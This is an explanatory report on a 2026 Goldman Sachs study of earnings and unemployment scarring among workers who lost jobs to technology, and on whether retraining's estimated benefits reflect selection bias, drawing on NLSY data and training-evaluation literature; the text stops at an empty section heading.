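# Retraining and Unemployment Risk After Technological Job Loss: The Goldman Sachs Study of April 2026

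## What the Goldman Sachs study measured

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels reported that American workers who retrained after losing a job to technological change were about 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again than those who did not. The retrained workers' inflation-adjusted pay also grew about 2 percentage points more over the following ten years.

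Both estimates come from a research note of 6 April 2026. The note is mainly about scarring, economists' term for harm to pay and employment that lasts for years after a job loss. Mei and Rindels examined how severe scarring had been for people whose occupations were shrinking because of technology, and retraining was one of the things that seemed to reduce it.

No open copy of the note has turned up, so the description below relies on press reports and the sentences they quote. The fullest account is *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which the business magazine Fortune ran on the day the note came out. The press reports leave out the list of occupations, the number of technology-displaced workers in the data, the statistical model and the margins of error, all of which a reader would want in order to judge the results.

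Most of the results are differences in percentage points. For example, a drop in a worker's chance of renewed unemployment from 40% to 30% is 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the original chance.

### Data and comparison groups

Mei and Rindels first identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most steeply in each decade since 1980. Going decade by decade matters because an occupation can be safe in one period and collapse in the next. The press reports do not include their method for separating declines caused by technology from those caused by other factors, such as imports.

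A Goldman Sachs note of 22 October 2026 illustrates the kind of work involved, though its list of occupations is not the one behind the April results. According to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese-language report by 赵, the note covered 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including typists, telephone operators, file clerks, meter readers and travel agents. Employment in these occupations fell by about 25% on average in the five years after the technology arrived. Photo processors fared worst, losing nearly 60% of their jobs to digital photography.

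The economists then traced what happened to people who had worked in the shrinking occupations. They used two cohorts from the National Longitudinal Surveys, a US government programme that interviews the same people repeatedly over their lives. The table's figures for the older cohort come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NLSY79 Data Overview*. The figures for the younger cohort come from the bureau's *NLSY97 Data Overview* and May 2026 technical note, *Labor Market Experience, Education, Partner Status, and Health for those Born 1980-1984*.

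| | Older cohort (NLSY79) | Younger cohort (NLSY97) |
|---|---|---|
| Years of birth | 1957–1964 | 1980–1984 |
| Original sample | 12,686 | 8,984 |
| Age at the start | 14 to 22 at first interview in 1979 | 12 to 16 at the end of 1996 |
| Interviews | Yearly 1979–1994, then every two years | Yearly 1997–2011, then every two years |
| Respondents in a recent round | 6,413 (2022) | 6,569 (2023–24) |

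The original samples add up to 21,670 people, which fits the "more than 20,000" in the press reports. The older cohort later shrank partly because the survey dropped most of a military sample after 1984 and a sample of economically disadvantaged young people after 1990, which left 9,964 people eligible for interview. Neither cohort includes anyone who moved to the United States after its first interviews.

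Surveys of this kind suit the question because they cover what happens between interviews. For the younger cohort, interviewers collect the start and end dates of every job, which the survey uses to build a week-by-week record of work, hours and earnings. Respondents who miss a round report on the whole gap when they return. Researchers can therefore count the weeks between jobs and identify a second spell of unemployment that a snapshot every two years would miss.

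However, the birth years of the people surveyed limit what the data can show about job loss late in a career. The oldest turned 32 in 1989, so nobody in the surveys could have lost a job at 50 in the first wave of office computers. Members of the older cohort reached 50 between 2007 and 2014, and the younger cohort has not reached that age yet. The evidence on late-career job loss therefore comes from a single generation, over a fairly short period that includes a severe recession.

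Mei and Rindels then compared three groups. Technology-displaced workers had lost a job in one of the shrinking occupations, other displaced workers had lost a job in a more stable occupation, and never-displaced workers took part in the same surveys but did not lose a job in this way. Comparing technology-displaced workers with never-displaced workers gives the whole gap that opens after this kind of job loss. Comparing them with other displaced workers removes the part that tends to follow any job loss and leaves the part associated with a shrinking occupation.

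The label "technology-displaced" refers to a worker's occupation, not the reason for the dismissal. A file clerk whose employer went bankrupt would presumably count as technology-displaced, even if no software had taken over the filing. Some press reports blur this distinction. For instance, Sor (2026), in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'*, at one point described the comparison group as people who lost their jobs "for other reasons", but the bank's wording, as Sor quotes it, contrasts "technology-disrupted occupations" with "more stable occupations".

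In this study, retraining means taking part in a vocational or technical programme within three years of losing a job. The surveys make a similar distinction. In the technical note for the younger cohort, the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines regular school as schooling that offers an academic diploma or degree, and generally counts courses at technical institutes and programmes for trade licences as training. If Mei and Rindels followed that distinction, a laid-off bookkeeper who studied for a welding certificate would count as retrained, but one who enrolled for a bachelor's degree would not. Workers chose whether to enrol, so the retraining estimates are open to selection bias, the error that arises when people who retrain differ from those who do not in ways that also affect their later work.

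### Losses over ten years

Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) quotes Mei as writing that technology-displaced workers took about one month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers. Their inflation-adjusted earnings were more than 3% lower once they were back at work, while other displaced workers suffered "negligible losses". In these data, the pay cut on re-employment was therefore associated with the occupation a worker had lost rather than with job loss alone.

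Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of technology-displaced workers grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of never-displaced workers and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, according to the note, as quoted by Lichtenberg. These figures imply that other displaced workers' earnings grew nearly 5 points less than those of never-displaced workers. About half of the ten-year gap was therefore associated with job loss of any sort, and the other half with job loss in a shrinking occupation. The ten-year figure may already include the initial 3%, so adding the two could count it twice.

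As a hypothetical example, suppose a never-displaced worker's real pay rises by 20% in ten years, from $50,000 to $60,000. A worker with the same starting pay who was displaced for reasons other than technology would see growth of about 15%, to $57,500. A technology-displaced worker would see growth of about 10%, to $55,000. The press reports give only the gaps in growth between the groups, not each group's growth, so the true dollar amounts could be larger or smaller.

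Some coverage got this wrong. Wilkins, in *People Who Lose Their Job to AI*, wrote that displaced workers' earnings grew at a rate "nearly 10 percent slower than their peers". Growth 10% slower than 20% is 18%, which would take the worker in the example to $59,000, a shortfall of $1,000 a year at the end of the decade instead of $5,000. Wallace, in the CNN report *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, came closer but described a gap in the level of earnings, with technology-displaced workers 10 percentage points "below" others after ten years. In the example, the displaced worker earns about 8% less, because the $5,000 shortfall is measured against $60,000 rather than $50,000.

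Along with lower pay, technology-displaced workers faced a higher risk of becoming unemployed again for ten years after the first job loss, as Sor reported. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which looked back on the study in October, also described the odds as persistently higher. Neither source gives a figure for the increase, which is a real gap in the public record because the most striking claim about retraining concerns this risk.

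The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies people as unemployed if they did no work in a given period but looked for work or were on layoff. Those who neither worked nor looked are out of the labour force. A worker who stops looking is therefore no longer counted as unemployed, even without having found a job.

Mei and Rindels also found that people who lost a job to technology early in their careers, between the ages of 25 and 35, built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. At any given age, they were less likely to be married than workers who had never been displaced.

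### Occupational downgrading

Mei and Rindels pointed to occupational downgrading to explain why the losses lasted. Technology-displaced workers tended to move into more routine work that required fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. Mei and Rindels thought this was probably because the technology that eliminated the workers' old jobs had also reduced the value of the skills used in them.

A travel agent may lose a job when customers begin to book online. The agent knows fare rules and connections and can plan complicated trips and advise clients, but other agencies are closing too, and few employers outside the trade will pay for knowledge of fare rules. If the agent takes a job entering orders in a warehouse office, the pay is a little lower at first, and the gap grows with time because the new job offers less to learn and fewer chances for promotion. By contrast, an accountant who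 loses a job at a failing firm can use the same skills elsewhere for about the same pay, because other firms still need accountants.

The case is hypothetical, but it shows how one mechanism could produce both a small initial pay cut and a much larger gap after ten years. It would also help explain repeat unemployment, because a worker who moves down from one shrinking occupation may land in another. Order entry is a routine task, and order clerks are on Goldman Sachs' October list of occupations that technology has hit.

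Retrained workers tended to move the other way, up into roles "with higher abstract content", as Mei and Rindels wrote in the passage that Wallace quotes. Abstract work relies on analysis, judgement and advanced skills, and earlier computer technology tended to complement it. For example, a spreadsheet makes a financial analyst more productive but leaves a clerk who adds up columns with less to do. On this account, retraining protected people by moving them into work that was less exposed to later automation.

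### Who lost less, and what recessions added

Over the ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative earnings losses about half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to flexibility. These workers changed occupation more readily and moved towards more analytical work, the reverse of downgrading. The three characteristics often go together, and the press reports do not make clear whether Mei and Rindels separated them, or whether a young worker without a degree in a small town also had smaller losses.

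People who had spent less time in the job they lost also did better. Mei, quoted by Lichtenberg, attributed this to their skills being "less occupation-specific and therefore more transferable". This fits the downgrading account well. Someone who works as a typesetter for twenty years builds up a great deal of skill that only a printer will pay for, and all of it loses its value at once.

The study compares people who had a job and lost it, so it leaves out graduates who have never been hired. If a technology reduces the hiring of beginners more than it increases layoffs, these comparisons miss most of the harm to young workers. The result for younger workers is therefore weaker reassurance about recent graduates and AI than several reports suggested.

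Firms shed routine jobs disproportionately in downturns, when the pressure to cut costs is strongest. For workers who lost jobs to technology in a recession, the gap with other displaced workers widened by about three weeks of unemployment. The gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labour force each widened by 5 percentage points. If the three weeks come on top of the average delay of a month, these workers searched for about seven weeks longer than people who lost more stable kinds of jobs.

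### The workers in the data did not lose their jobs to AI

Many headlines presented the study as a finding about AI. *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), went furthest, treating the study as evidence that the use of AI systems has "directly caused" harm to workers. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated and not its official view.

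Nobody in these data was known to have lost a job to AI. The technologies studied were earlier ones, such as the office computers of the 1980s, as Wilkins acknowledged in an article whose headline was about AI. The latest interviews with the younger cohort date from 2023–24, so anyone with a full ten years of follow-up must have lost the job by about 2014, long before offices began using chatbots.

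Mei and Rindels inferred that displacement by AI "could impose lasting costs on affected workers". The inference holds to the extent that AI displaces people as earlier technologies did. The study's account of recovery gives a reason to doubt this. Workers did well by moving into analytical jobs that computers complemented, but AI can now do many of the tasks in such jobs and may leave fewer of them.

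Other Goldman Sachs research deals with AI directly and is easily confused with the April note. The bank had earlier estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers, about 11 million people. Reporters often set this forecast beside the historical results, which neither confirm nor contradict it. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* summarises a separate study by the economist Elsie Peng of AI's present effect on employment. Peng found that jobs were disappearing where AI substitutes for workers and growing where it assists them, with a modest net loss, which Sor put at around 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Mei did not publish first results for people who had lost AI-exposed jobs, meaning jobs many of whose tasks AI can do, until October 2026, and layoffs from such jobs were not necessarily caused by AI.

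## How large the benefit of retraining was

Workers who retrained after losing a job to technology had about 2 percentage points more cumulative real wage growth over the next ten years than displaced workers who did not retrain. Their risk of unemployment was about 10 percentage points lower. Lichtenberg and Sor give the same two numbers but describe the unemployment result differently, and how much that result is worth to a worker depends heavily on which description is right.

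### The wage gain beside the losses

A 2-point gain is about a fifth of the ten-year gap of nearly 10 points with never-displaced workers, and two fifths of the 5-point gap with other displaced workers. The average retrained worker would therefore still have ended the decade well behind people who never lost a job, and some way behind people who lost one in a more stable occupation.

These fractions assume that the gain and the losses are in the same measure of pay, which is not certain. The losses are in earnings, but both Lichtenberg and Sor describe the retraining gain as wage growth. Earnings usually means total pay, which falls when someone works fewer hours or weeks, while a wage is often pay per hour. If Mei and Rindels used hourly wages for the retraining result, that result leaves out any change in hours, and retraining may have closed more or less than a fifth of the earnings gap.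 They may instead have used the two words interchangeably.

The average loss presumably includes the workers who retrained. If one in five retrained, a 10-point average gap would mean a gap of 8.4 points for them and 10.4 points for everyone else. Retraining would still have closed about a fifth of the gap.

Age, education and location made a bigger difference than retraining did. The average loss was nearly 10 points, and losses were half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers. If both figures refer to the same gap in earnings growth, the difference between these workers and other technology-displaced workers was at least about 5 points.

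In the earlier hypothetical of a $50,000 job, two percentage points of extra wage growth would raise the technology-displaced worker's pay to $56,000 after ten years instead of $55,000. If the gain builds evenly, from $100 in the first year to $1,000 in the tenth, it totals $5,500.

The total depends on when the gain arrives. Some workers did not start a course until the third year after losing their jobs. If the gain began only after that year and then grew evenly to the same $1,000, it would total $4,000. If retrained workers found better-paid jobs immediately and kept the full $1,000 advantage for all ten years, the gain would total $10,000. A worker who keeps the advantage beyond year ten would gain more, but the published estimate stops there. These totals are before subtracting the cost of the course and any pay the worker gave up to attend it.

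### Two descriptions of the unemployment result

Lichtenberg writes that retrained workers had a lower probability of "returning to unemployment". This most naturally means that fewer of them became unemployed again at any point in the ten years. Sor writes of their probability of "being unemployed over that period", which could mean the same thing or could mean the chance that a worker was unemployed at any given time during the decade.

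The two measures can differ widely. Someone who is unemployed once, for six months in ten years, counts fully towards the first measure because they have returned to unemployment, but they are unemployed for only 5% of the decade.

The other results in the coverage suggest that the retraining figure refers to the risk of repeat unemployment. Sor describes the lasting harm from technological job loss as a higher risk of another "unemployment spell", and Lichtenberg used similar words when he returned to the study in October. The recession result in his April article, a further 5 points of risk, also concerns a return to unemployment. Mei and Rindels could have used a different measure for retraining alone, but that would be odd.

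The size of the estimate is another reason to prefer this reading. For retraining to lower the chance of being unemployed at any given time by 10 points, workers who did not retrain must have been unemployed for at least 10% of the decade, or a full year, on average. Recent Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, which Lichtenberg cites in the October article, suggest that this would be a high average. Among people aged 25 to 54 who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, 72.9% were working again by January 2026. The other 27% include people who had stopped looking for work and so do not count as unemployed. The figures also cover only the first three years after a job loss, when joblessness is likely to be highest. An average reduction of 10 points over a decade would therefore have to remove a large part of the unemployment that displaced workers normally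 face.

It would also fit poorly with the wage estimate. If the share of a group in work rises from 80% to 90%, the group's average earnings rise by an eighth, even if nobody gets a better wage. A gain of only 2 points is hard to reconcile with that unless the wage estimate leaves out people who were not working. The evidence therefore leans towards repeat unemployment, but only the wording of the original note could settle this.

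Even then, the relative reduction in risk would remain unknown, because the press reports do not give the risk among workers who did not retrain. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of them became unemployed again, compared with 50% of those who retrained. Retraining would then be associated with a one-sixth reduction in risk. If the figures were 20% and 10%, the difference would still be 10 percentage points, but the reduction would be one half.

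In either case, ten fewer people in every hundred become unemployed again, so ten workers would have to retrain for one to avoid another spell of unemployment. But half of those who retrain still lose work again with the higher baseline, compared with only a tenth with the lower one.

The press reports also omit the increase in unemployment risk after a technological job loss, so nobody can work out from them how much of that increase retraining offset. The closest available comparison is the recession result. If both estimates use the same measure, the difference associated with retraining was twice the 5 points that a recession added to the gap in risk between technology-displaced and other displaced workers.

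In the October research, Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs were roughly 10 percentage points more likely than other displaced workers to still be unemployed a year later. This figure is easily confused with the similar retraining result, but it measures harm to a different group of workers, not the effect of retraining.

### What the lower risk is worth

The choice between the two descriptions makes a larger difference in money than the wage estimate does. If a later spell of unemployment costs the worker in the $50,000 job $20,000, or about five months' pay, and ten people in a hundred avoid one such spell, the average saving is $2,000 for each person who retrained. That is less than half of the $5,500 from higher wages.

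If each person is instead 10 percentage points less likely to be out of work at any given time, the average worker gains one year of employment over ten years. At the starting salary, that year is worth $50,000, or 25 times as much. Doubling the wage estimate from 2 points to 4 would add only another $5,500.

Another possible definition falls between these two. Researchers with yearly records often count whether a person was unemployed at any time in each year. A 10-point reduction on that measure, repeated every year, would mean an average of one fewer year with unemployment per person over the decade. If each of those years contained one spell of unemployment costing $20,000, the average gain would be $20,000. Neither Lichtenberg nor Sor describes the result this way, but the phrase "returning to unemployment" could have this meaning.

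The $2,000 figure is sensitive to the assumed cost of a spell of unemployment. A second job loss can bring another lasting pay cut, as the first one did. If the total cost were $50,000, the average gain would be $5,000, close to the gain from higher wages. The benefit is also uneven, since only ten people in a hundred avoid a spell, and for them the savings are large. In that respect retraining resembles insurance, and a worker with few savings might value it at more than its average payout.

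All these calculations assume that less unemployment means more work, which is not always true. Someone on a full-time course who is not looking for a job counts as out of the labour force, not as unemployed. Six months is 5% of a decade, so if a worker takes a six-month course instead of spending that time looking for a job, the course alone would lower the chance of being unemployed at any given time by an average of 5 percentage points over the ten years, without any additional work. This matters much less for repeat unemployment, since taking a course does not by itself prevent a later layoff.

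### Why retraining may have helped

Mei and Rindels say retrained workers benefited because they tended to move up into abstract work. In the passage that Wallace quotes, they write that such jobs have "greater complementarity with information and communication technology", and that the move therefore reduced the workers' "exposure to future automation".

Complementarity is the important step in this argument. In a hypothetical example, a telephone operator loses a job when the employer installs automatic switching. If the operator moves to another switchboard, the same equipment may eliminate that job a few years later. Training as a network technician would instead lead to a job where further investment in the technology increases demand, because each new system has equipment to install and faults to diagnose.

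This would explain why the risk of repeat unemployment fell even though pay rose only a little. The new technician starts near the bottom of an unfamiliar occupation and may earn little more than before, but is less likely to lose the job in the next round of automation. The benefit should also grow over the decade as more rounds of automation occur. Year-by-year results could test that prediction, but the press reports give only ten-year totals.

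The explanation also fits the younger, college-educated and urban workers who lost less, because they too moved into more analytical jobs. Lichtenberg does not say they needed a course to do so. If changing occupation is what protects people, retraining is one of several ways to get that protection, and a course that does not lead to a different kind of job should help much less.

The evidence for why retraining helped is weaker than the evidence for the two estimates. Retrained workers tended to move into abstract work, but this does not show that the move produced the benefit. The courses may also have helped by putting people in touch with employers or giving them a certificate that recruiters recognised. A direct test would compare retrained workers who moved into abstract work with those who did not, but the coverage mentions no such comparison.

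Not every vocational course leads to abstract work. A bookkeeper who becomes a welder has retrained, but welding depends mostly on manual skill. The welder may still be safer from office software than the bookkeeper was, but not for the reason Mei and Rindels give. Their phrase "tend to" allows for such cases, but the published figures do not report them separately.

The study's conclusion is cautious. Sor quotes its statement that retraining programmes "could help to mitigate some of the negative effects" of losing a job to AI, with "modestly higher wages" and more stable employment. "Modestly" is a fair word for 2 points against a gap of nearly 10, and "could" reflects the fact that the statement applies a result about earlier technologies to AI. Some of the coverage was firmer. Lichtenberg wrote in April, without qualification, that retraining "helps cushion the blow".

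### What the press reports leave out

Apart from the baseline, the most important missing figure may be the number of people who retrained. The surveys followed more than 20,000 people, but only some lost a job in a shrinking occupation, and only some of those enrolled on a course. The estimates depend on that last group, which could be small.

The size of the groups affects how reliable the estimated benefit is. Suppose that 60% of workers who did not retrain became unemployed again, compared with 50% of those who did. With 500 people in the first group and 100 in the second, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. With 5,000 and 1,000 people, the margin shrinks to between 3 and 4 points, and a difference of 10 would be convincing. The press reports give neither the group sizes nor a margin of error, so a reader cannot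 tell which case is closer to the study. The wage estimate is even harder to judge, because pay varies so much from person to person that a gap of 2 points is difficult to detect in a small sample.

They also do not list the controls, the characteristics that the economists held constant when comparing the two groups. Without controls for age and education, for example, part of the difference could come from selection bias. It is also unclear whether retraining helped workers who lost their jobs for other reasons just as much. If it did, the benefit would not be specific to technological job loss.

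The coverage describes people who "participated" in programmes but doesn't report how long the courses lasted or how many people finished them. The retraining in these data may include two-week certificates, two-year technical programmes and courses that people abandoned after a month. If half the participants dropped out and gained nothing, an average gain of 2 points in wages and an average reduction of 10 points in unemployment risk would mean 4 and 20 points for those who finished.

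## Whether retraining caused the difference

Workers in the April study chose whether to retrain, so some of the gap between those who did and those who did not might have existed without any courses. Isolating the effect of the courses requires knowing how the retrained workers would have fared over the same ten years without retraining. Nobody can observe this outcome, which economists call the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from people who did not take a course.

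In the notation used by Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with training and Y(0) without it. The effect of a course on the people who took it is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among them. The data contain their Y(1) but never their Y(0). If a researcher substitutes the Y(0) of people who did not enrol, the result is:

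*observed gap = effect on those who retrained + gap that would have existed without retraining*

Selection bias is the gap between workers who retrained and those who didn't that would have existed even without retraining. Statistical adjustment removes it only if enrolment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption called unconfoundedness.

### Selection bias in both directions

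Suppose 900 people lose jobs to technology and retraining has no effect on any of them. Of these, 400 are highly motivated, and 30% of them become unemployed again within ten years, whether or not they take a course. Among the other 500, 60% do. Half of the highly motivated workers take a course, but only 20% of the others do.

| | Retrained | Of whom unemployed again | Did not retrain | Of whom unemployed again |
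|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly motivated | 200 | 60 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Less motivated | 100 | 60 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| All | 300 | 120 (40%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |

In this example, taking a course does not change either type of worker's risk. Retrained workers still have a risk 10 percentage points lower overall because two thirds of them are highly motivated, compared with one third of the workers who did not retrain. The same enrolment pattern would produce a 2-point gap in wage growth if highly motivated workers' pay grew 6 points more over the decade than other workers' pay. A 6-point difference is plausible, since losses in the April study were at least about 5 points smaller for younger, college-educated and urban workers than for others.

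If retraining had no effect, selection would have to be strong to produce the whole unemployment result. In the example, motivation halves the risk and makes people two and a half times as likely to enrol. If motivation instead lowered the risk from 45% to 30%, the gap would be 5 points. Selection bias could therefore more easily explain part of the 10-point gap than all of it.

The bias can also make retraining look less effective than it is, because a worker who quickly finds a good job has little reason to enrol. Suppose that retraining lowers everyone's risk of becoming unemployed again by 10 percentage points. Of 900 workers, 500 find good jobs quickly and would have a 30% risk without a course, but only 100 of them enrol. The other 400 struggle and would have a 60% risk without a course, and 200 of them enrol. Among the 300 who retrain, 120 (40%) become unemployed again, as do 240 (40%)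 of the 600 who do not retrain. A survey would show no benefit, even though the courses kept 30 people from becoming unemployed again.

Most displaced workers find work again within a few years, many presumably without retraining. Nearly two thirds of those who lost a long-held job in 2023–2025 were employed in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). Another 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force. People who stop looking for work probably seldom retrain, and they cannot count as unemployed again unless they start looking again. Including them would lower the measured risk among workers who did not retrain, and so understate the benefit of retraining.

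### A test against a randomised trial

The best-known test of such comparisons used the National Supported Work Demonstration, a training programme whose true effect was already known from a trial. The programme ran at ten US sites in the mid-1970s and gave disadvantaged people a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, with regular counselling. The participants were women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. Administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group, so the control group's outcomes were a sound estimate of how participants would have fared without the programme.

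LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, calculated from the trial that the programme had raised women's annual earnings by $851 and men's by $886, in 1982 dollars. He then replaced the control group with comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and the Current Population Survey, and applied the usual statistical adjustments, as a researcher without a trial would have to. For men, the results ranged from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. The table gives his estimates for men from the largest comparison group in each survey.

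| Adjusted for | Panel Study of Income Dynamics | Current Population Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| The same, plus earnings before the programme | −$2,119 | −$1,102 |
| All recorded characteristics | −$1,228 | −$805 |
| *Result of the trial* | *$886* | *$886* |

The unadjusted figures are far off because the groups had little in common. Men in the panel study earned $19,056 on average in 1975, while the trainees earned $3,066. Adding earlier earnings to the basic adjustment removed roughly two thirds of the remaining error. But even after adjusting for every recorded characteristic, a researcher would have concluded that the programme had, if anything, lowered men's pay.

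For women, by contrast, the estimates were mostly too high. One comparison group consisted of 118 women who headed households, had received welfare in 1975 and were out of work when surveyed in 1976. They seemed a good match because they earned $937 on average in 1975, close to the trainees' $895, and the estimates passed the standard statistical checks. Yet the estimated effect was roughly three and a half times the true effect, or about $2,100 too high.

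The control group's earnings help to explain the error. These women had applied for the programme and received nothing from it, but their average earnings rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979. Over the same period, earnings in the matched survey group rose only to $1,602. LaLonde narrowed the match further, to 57 women in metropolitan areas whose children were all of school age, and their earnings reached only $1,697. The applicants differed from the women in the surveys in some way that the surveys did not record, perhaps in their readiness to return to work.

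The problem in the April study is probably smaller than the largest errors for men suggest. Mei and Rindels compared people from the same surveys who had all lost jobs in shrinking occupations, and these people were much more alike than the disadvantaged trainees and established household heads. The comparison with the 118 women is a better parallel, because those women resembled the trainees in the available records.

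LaLonde warned policymakers that non-experimental evaluations of training might contain "large and unknown biases". By the time his article appeared, random assignment was already planned, at least tentatively, at some sites of a later federal programme under the Job Training Partnership Act.

### What statistical adjustment can remove

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion from some of the same data. They used men with two years of earlier earnings on record, for whom the trial showed a gain of $1,794. They estimated each man's probability of being in the programme, known as a propensity score, from his recorded characteristics, and compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the trial result.

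Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with a range of newer methods. Several estimates came close to $1,794 when the comparison group came from the Current Population Survey, but they ranged from $4 to $2,420 when it came from the panel study. Imbens and Xu then dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which brought the estimates closer together. In the panel-study sample, however, the estimates now consistently showed a loss, while the trial showed a gain of $306 for the same kind of men. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason.

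They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. The programme could not have changed earnings in 1975, before the men joined it. The trial data correctly gave a result near zero, but every non-trial method gave a large negative one. The trainees and the survey members therefore still differed after adjustment for 1974 earnings and personal characteristics. Adding the 1975 figures may not have removed the rest of the difference, so the close match with the trial in one sample is weak evidence that the methods work in general.

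The most useful adjustment to the April study would be for earnings and spells of unemployment before the job loss, which the National Longitudinal Surveys record in detail. Adjusting for the lost occupation would also help, because typists and photo processors may have differed both in how often they enrolled and in how quickly their work disappeared. Comparing typists with other typists removes that difference. Matching would ensure that each retrained worker is compared with a similar worker who did not retrain. Without it, the result depends on a formula that extrapolates from dissimilar workers.

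None of these adjustments can remove a difference that the survey did not record. Imbens and Xu give perseverance as an example. Another would be a relative's promise of a job at the end of the course. Comparing the change in each worker's earnings, instead of the level, cancels out traits that stay constant, but it does not help if people enrol just as their circumstances or attitudes are changing. When LaLonde applied that method to the women in his data, the estimates ranged from $1,833 to $3,578, and all were too high.

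Adjusting for too much can also hide part of retraining's effect. If Mei and Rindels had held workers' new occupations constant, their estimate would have left out any benefit of retraining that came from moving into more analytical jobs.

### The three-year window

Events in the three years after a job loss affect whether people enrol in retraining, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

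Some of the difference could come from when researchers began counting unemployment among retrained workers, which the press reports do not make clear. If courses had no effect and every displaced worker had a 5% chance each year of becoming unemployed again, 40% would do so within ten years. But if researchers counted only from the end of a course until ten years after the original job loss, a worker who finished at the end of the third year would be followed for only seven years, and the chance of a recorded return to unemployment would fall to 30%. The shorter count alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points. This is an extreme case, because some people enrol much sooner. Following everyone for the same length of time would avoid the problem.

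In other cases the window makes retraining look worse than it is. Some workers find a job, lose it in the second year and then enrol in a course because they lost it. They count both as retrained and as unemployed again, although the second job loss came before the course. If 60 of 300 retrained workers enrolled for this reason, and 40% of the other 240 later became unemployed again, the measured risk for the whole group would be 52%.

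Employers may also send new recruits on courses, in which case the job leads to the training. If the study's definition of retraining includes such courses, which is unclear, then people who were already back in stable work count as successes for retraining.

Estimates of wage growth also depend on the starting point. Trainees in the 1970s programme had seen their earnings fall before they joined, so some recovery was likely even without training. If Mei and Rindels measured growth from the first job after displacement, workers who had taken the deepest pay cuts had the most pay to regain. If those workers were also more likely to enrol, the estimate would overstate the benefit of retraining.

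A better approach is to compare people who start a course in a given month with similar people who are still out of work and have not yet started one, including those who enrol later. Fredriksson and Johansson (2004), in *Dynamic Treatment Assignment*, developed methods for programmes that people can enter at different times and applied one to an employment subsidy scheme. Participants seemed to find work more slowly during the scheme, but their chances jumped when it ended. A single ten-year total cannot separate such a delay from the later benefit.

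### Limits of the survey sample

Close matching requires many people. If 300 workers retrained, dividing them by sex, by whether they had a degree and by the four decades of the study would create 16 groups averaging fewer than 20 people. In a group of 20, one more unemployed person raises the unemployment rate by 5 percentage points.

The surveys also lost members over time, some of them through death. The 2022 round reached about 64% of the older cohort's eligible members, and the 2023–24 round reached 73% of the younger cohort's original sample. If half of all workers became unemployed again with or without retraining, but one in five of the retrained workers who did so then left the survey, the measured risk for retrained workers would fall to 44%. If the missing people were instead workers who had not retrained, any benefit from retraining would look too small.

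Even the 1970s trial had a milder form of this problem. The interview scheduled for the 27th month was completed by 72% of trainees and 68% of the control group. LaLonde thought any resulting bias might be small. The bias may also be small in the April study, though ten years allow more time for the groups to diverge.

Different courses also attract different people. A two-year technical programme is easier for workers with savings or a partner's income, who can also wait longer for a secure job. If long courses had better results, the reason could be the teaching or the students' finances. Comparing people who finished a course with those who dropped out has a similar weakness, since the qualities that help someone finish may also help them keep a job.

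The evidence is thinnest for older workers. Full ten-year results for people who lost a job at 35 or later come only from the older cohort. For job loss at 50 or later, those results cover only people who lost work between about 2007 and 2012. An average across all ages could be badly wrong for a typist of 52 even if it is accurate for one of 28. The gap is serious because, as Lichtenberg reported, workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest by the loss of AI-exposed jobs in the October research.

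### What the full note could settle

Mei and Rindels may have avoided several of these problems by adjusting for earlier earnings and occupation, following everyone for the same length of time and excluding employers' courses. The full note could show whether they took each of these steps.

It might also contain a placebo test. With years of work history from before each job loss, the economists could check whether people who later retrained had already been unemployed less often than similar workers who didn't retrain. If so, part of the 10-point gap existed before anyone took a course. Long histories make such tests more informative. Imbens and Xu found that data on Massachusetts lottery players, which included six years of earlier earnings, passed easily.

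Other weaknesses would remain whatever the note contains. Workers chose whether to enrol, the data include few people who lost jobs late in their careers, and some participants dropped out of the surveys. A placebo test would also miss motivation that began with the job loss, as when a layoff pushes someone to leave a declining trade. To rule that out, something other than the worker's choice has to determine who enrols, such as a lottery for places or which caseworker happens to handle a claim.

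## Retraining of displaced workers in government records

Tax, benefit and college records cover far more people than the surveys behind the April study, and they show pay quarter by quarter without relying on anyone's memory. To address selection bias, some researchers use each worker's long earnings history to estimate what that worker would have earned without a course. Others compare workers whose cases were assigned, more or less by chance, to officials who differ in how readily they approve help.

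### Whether lost skills explain the losses

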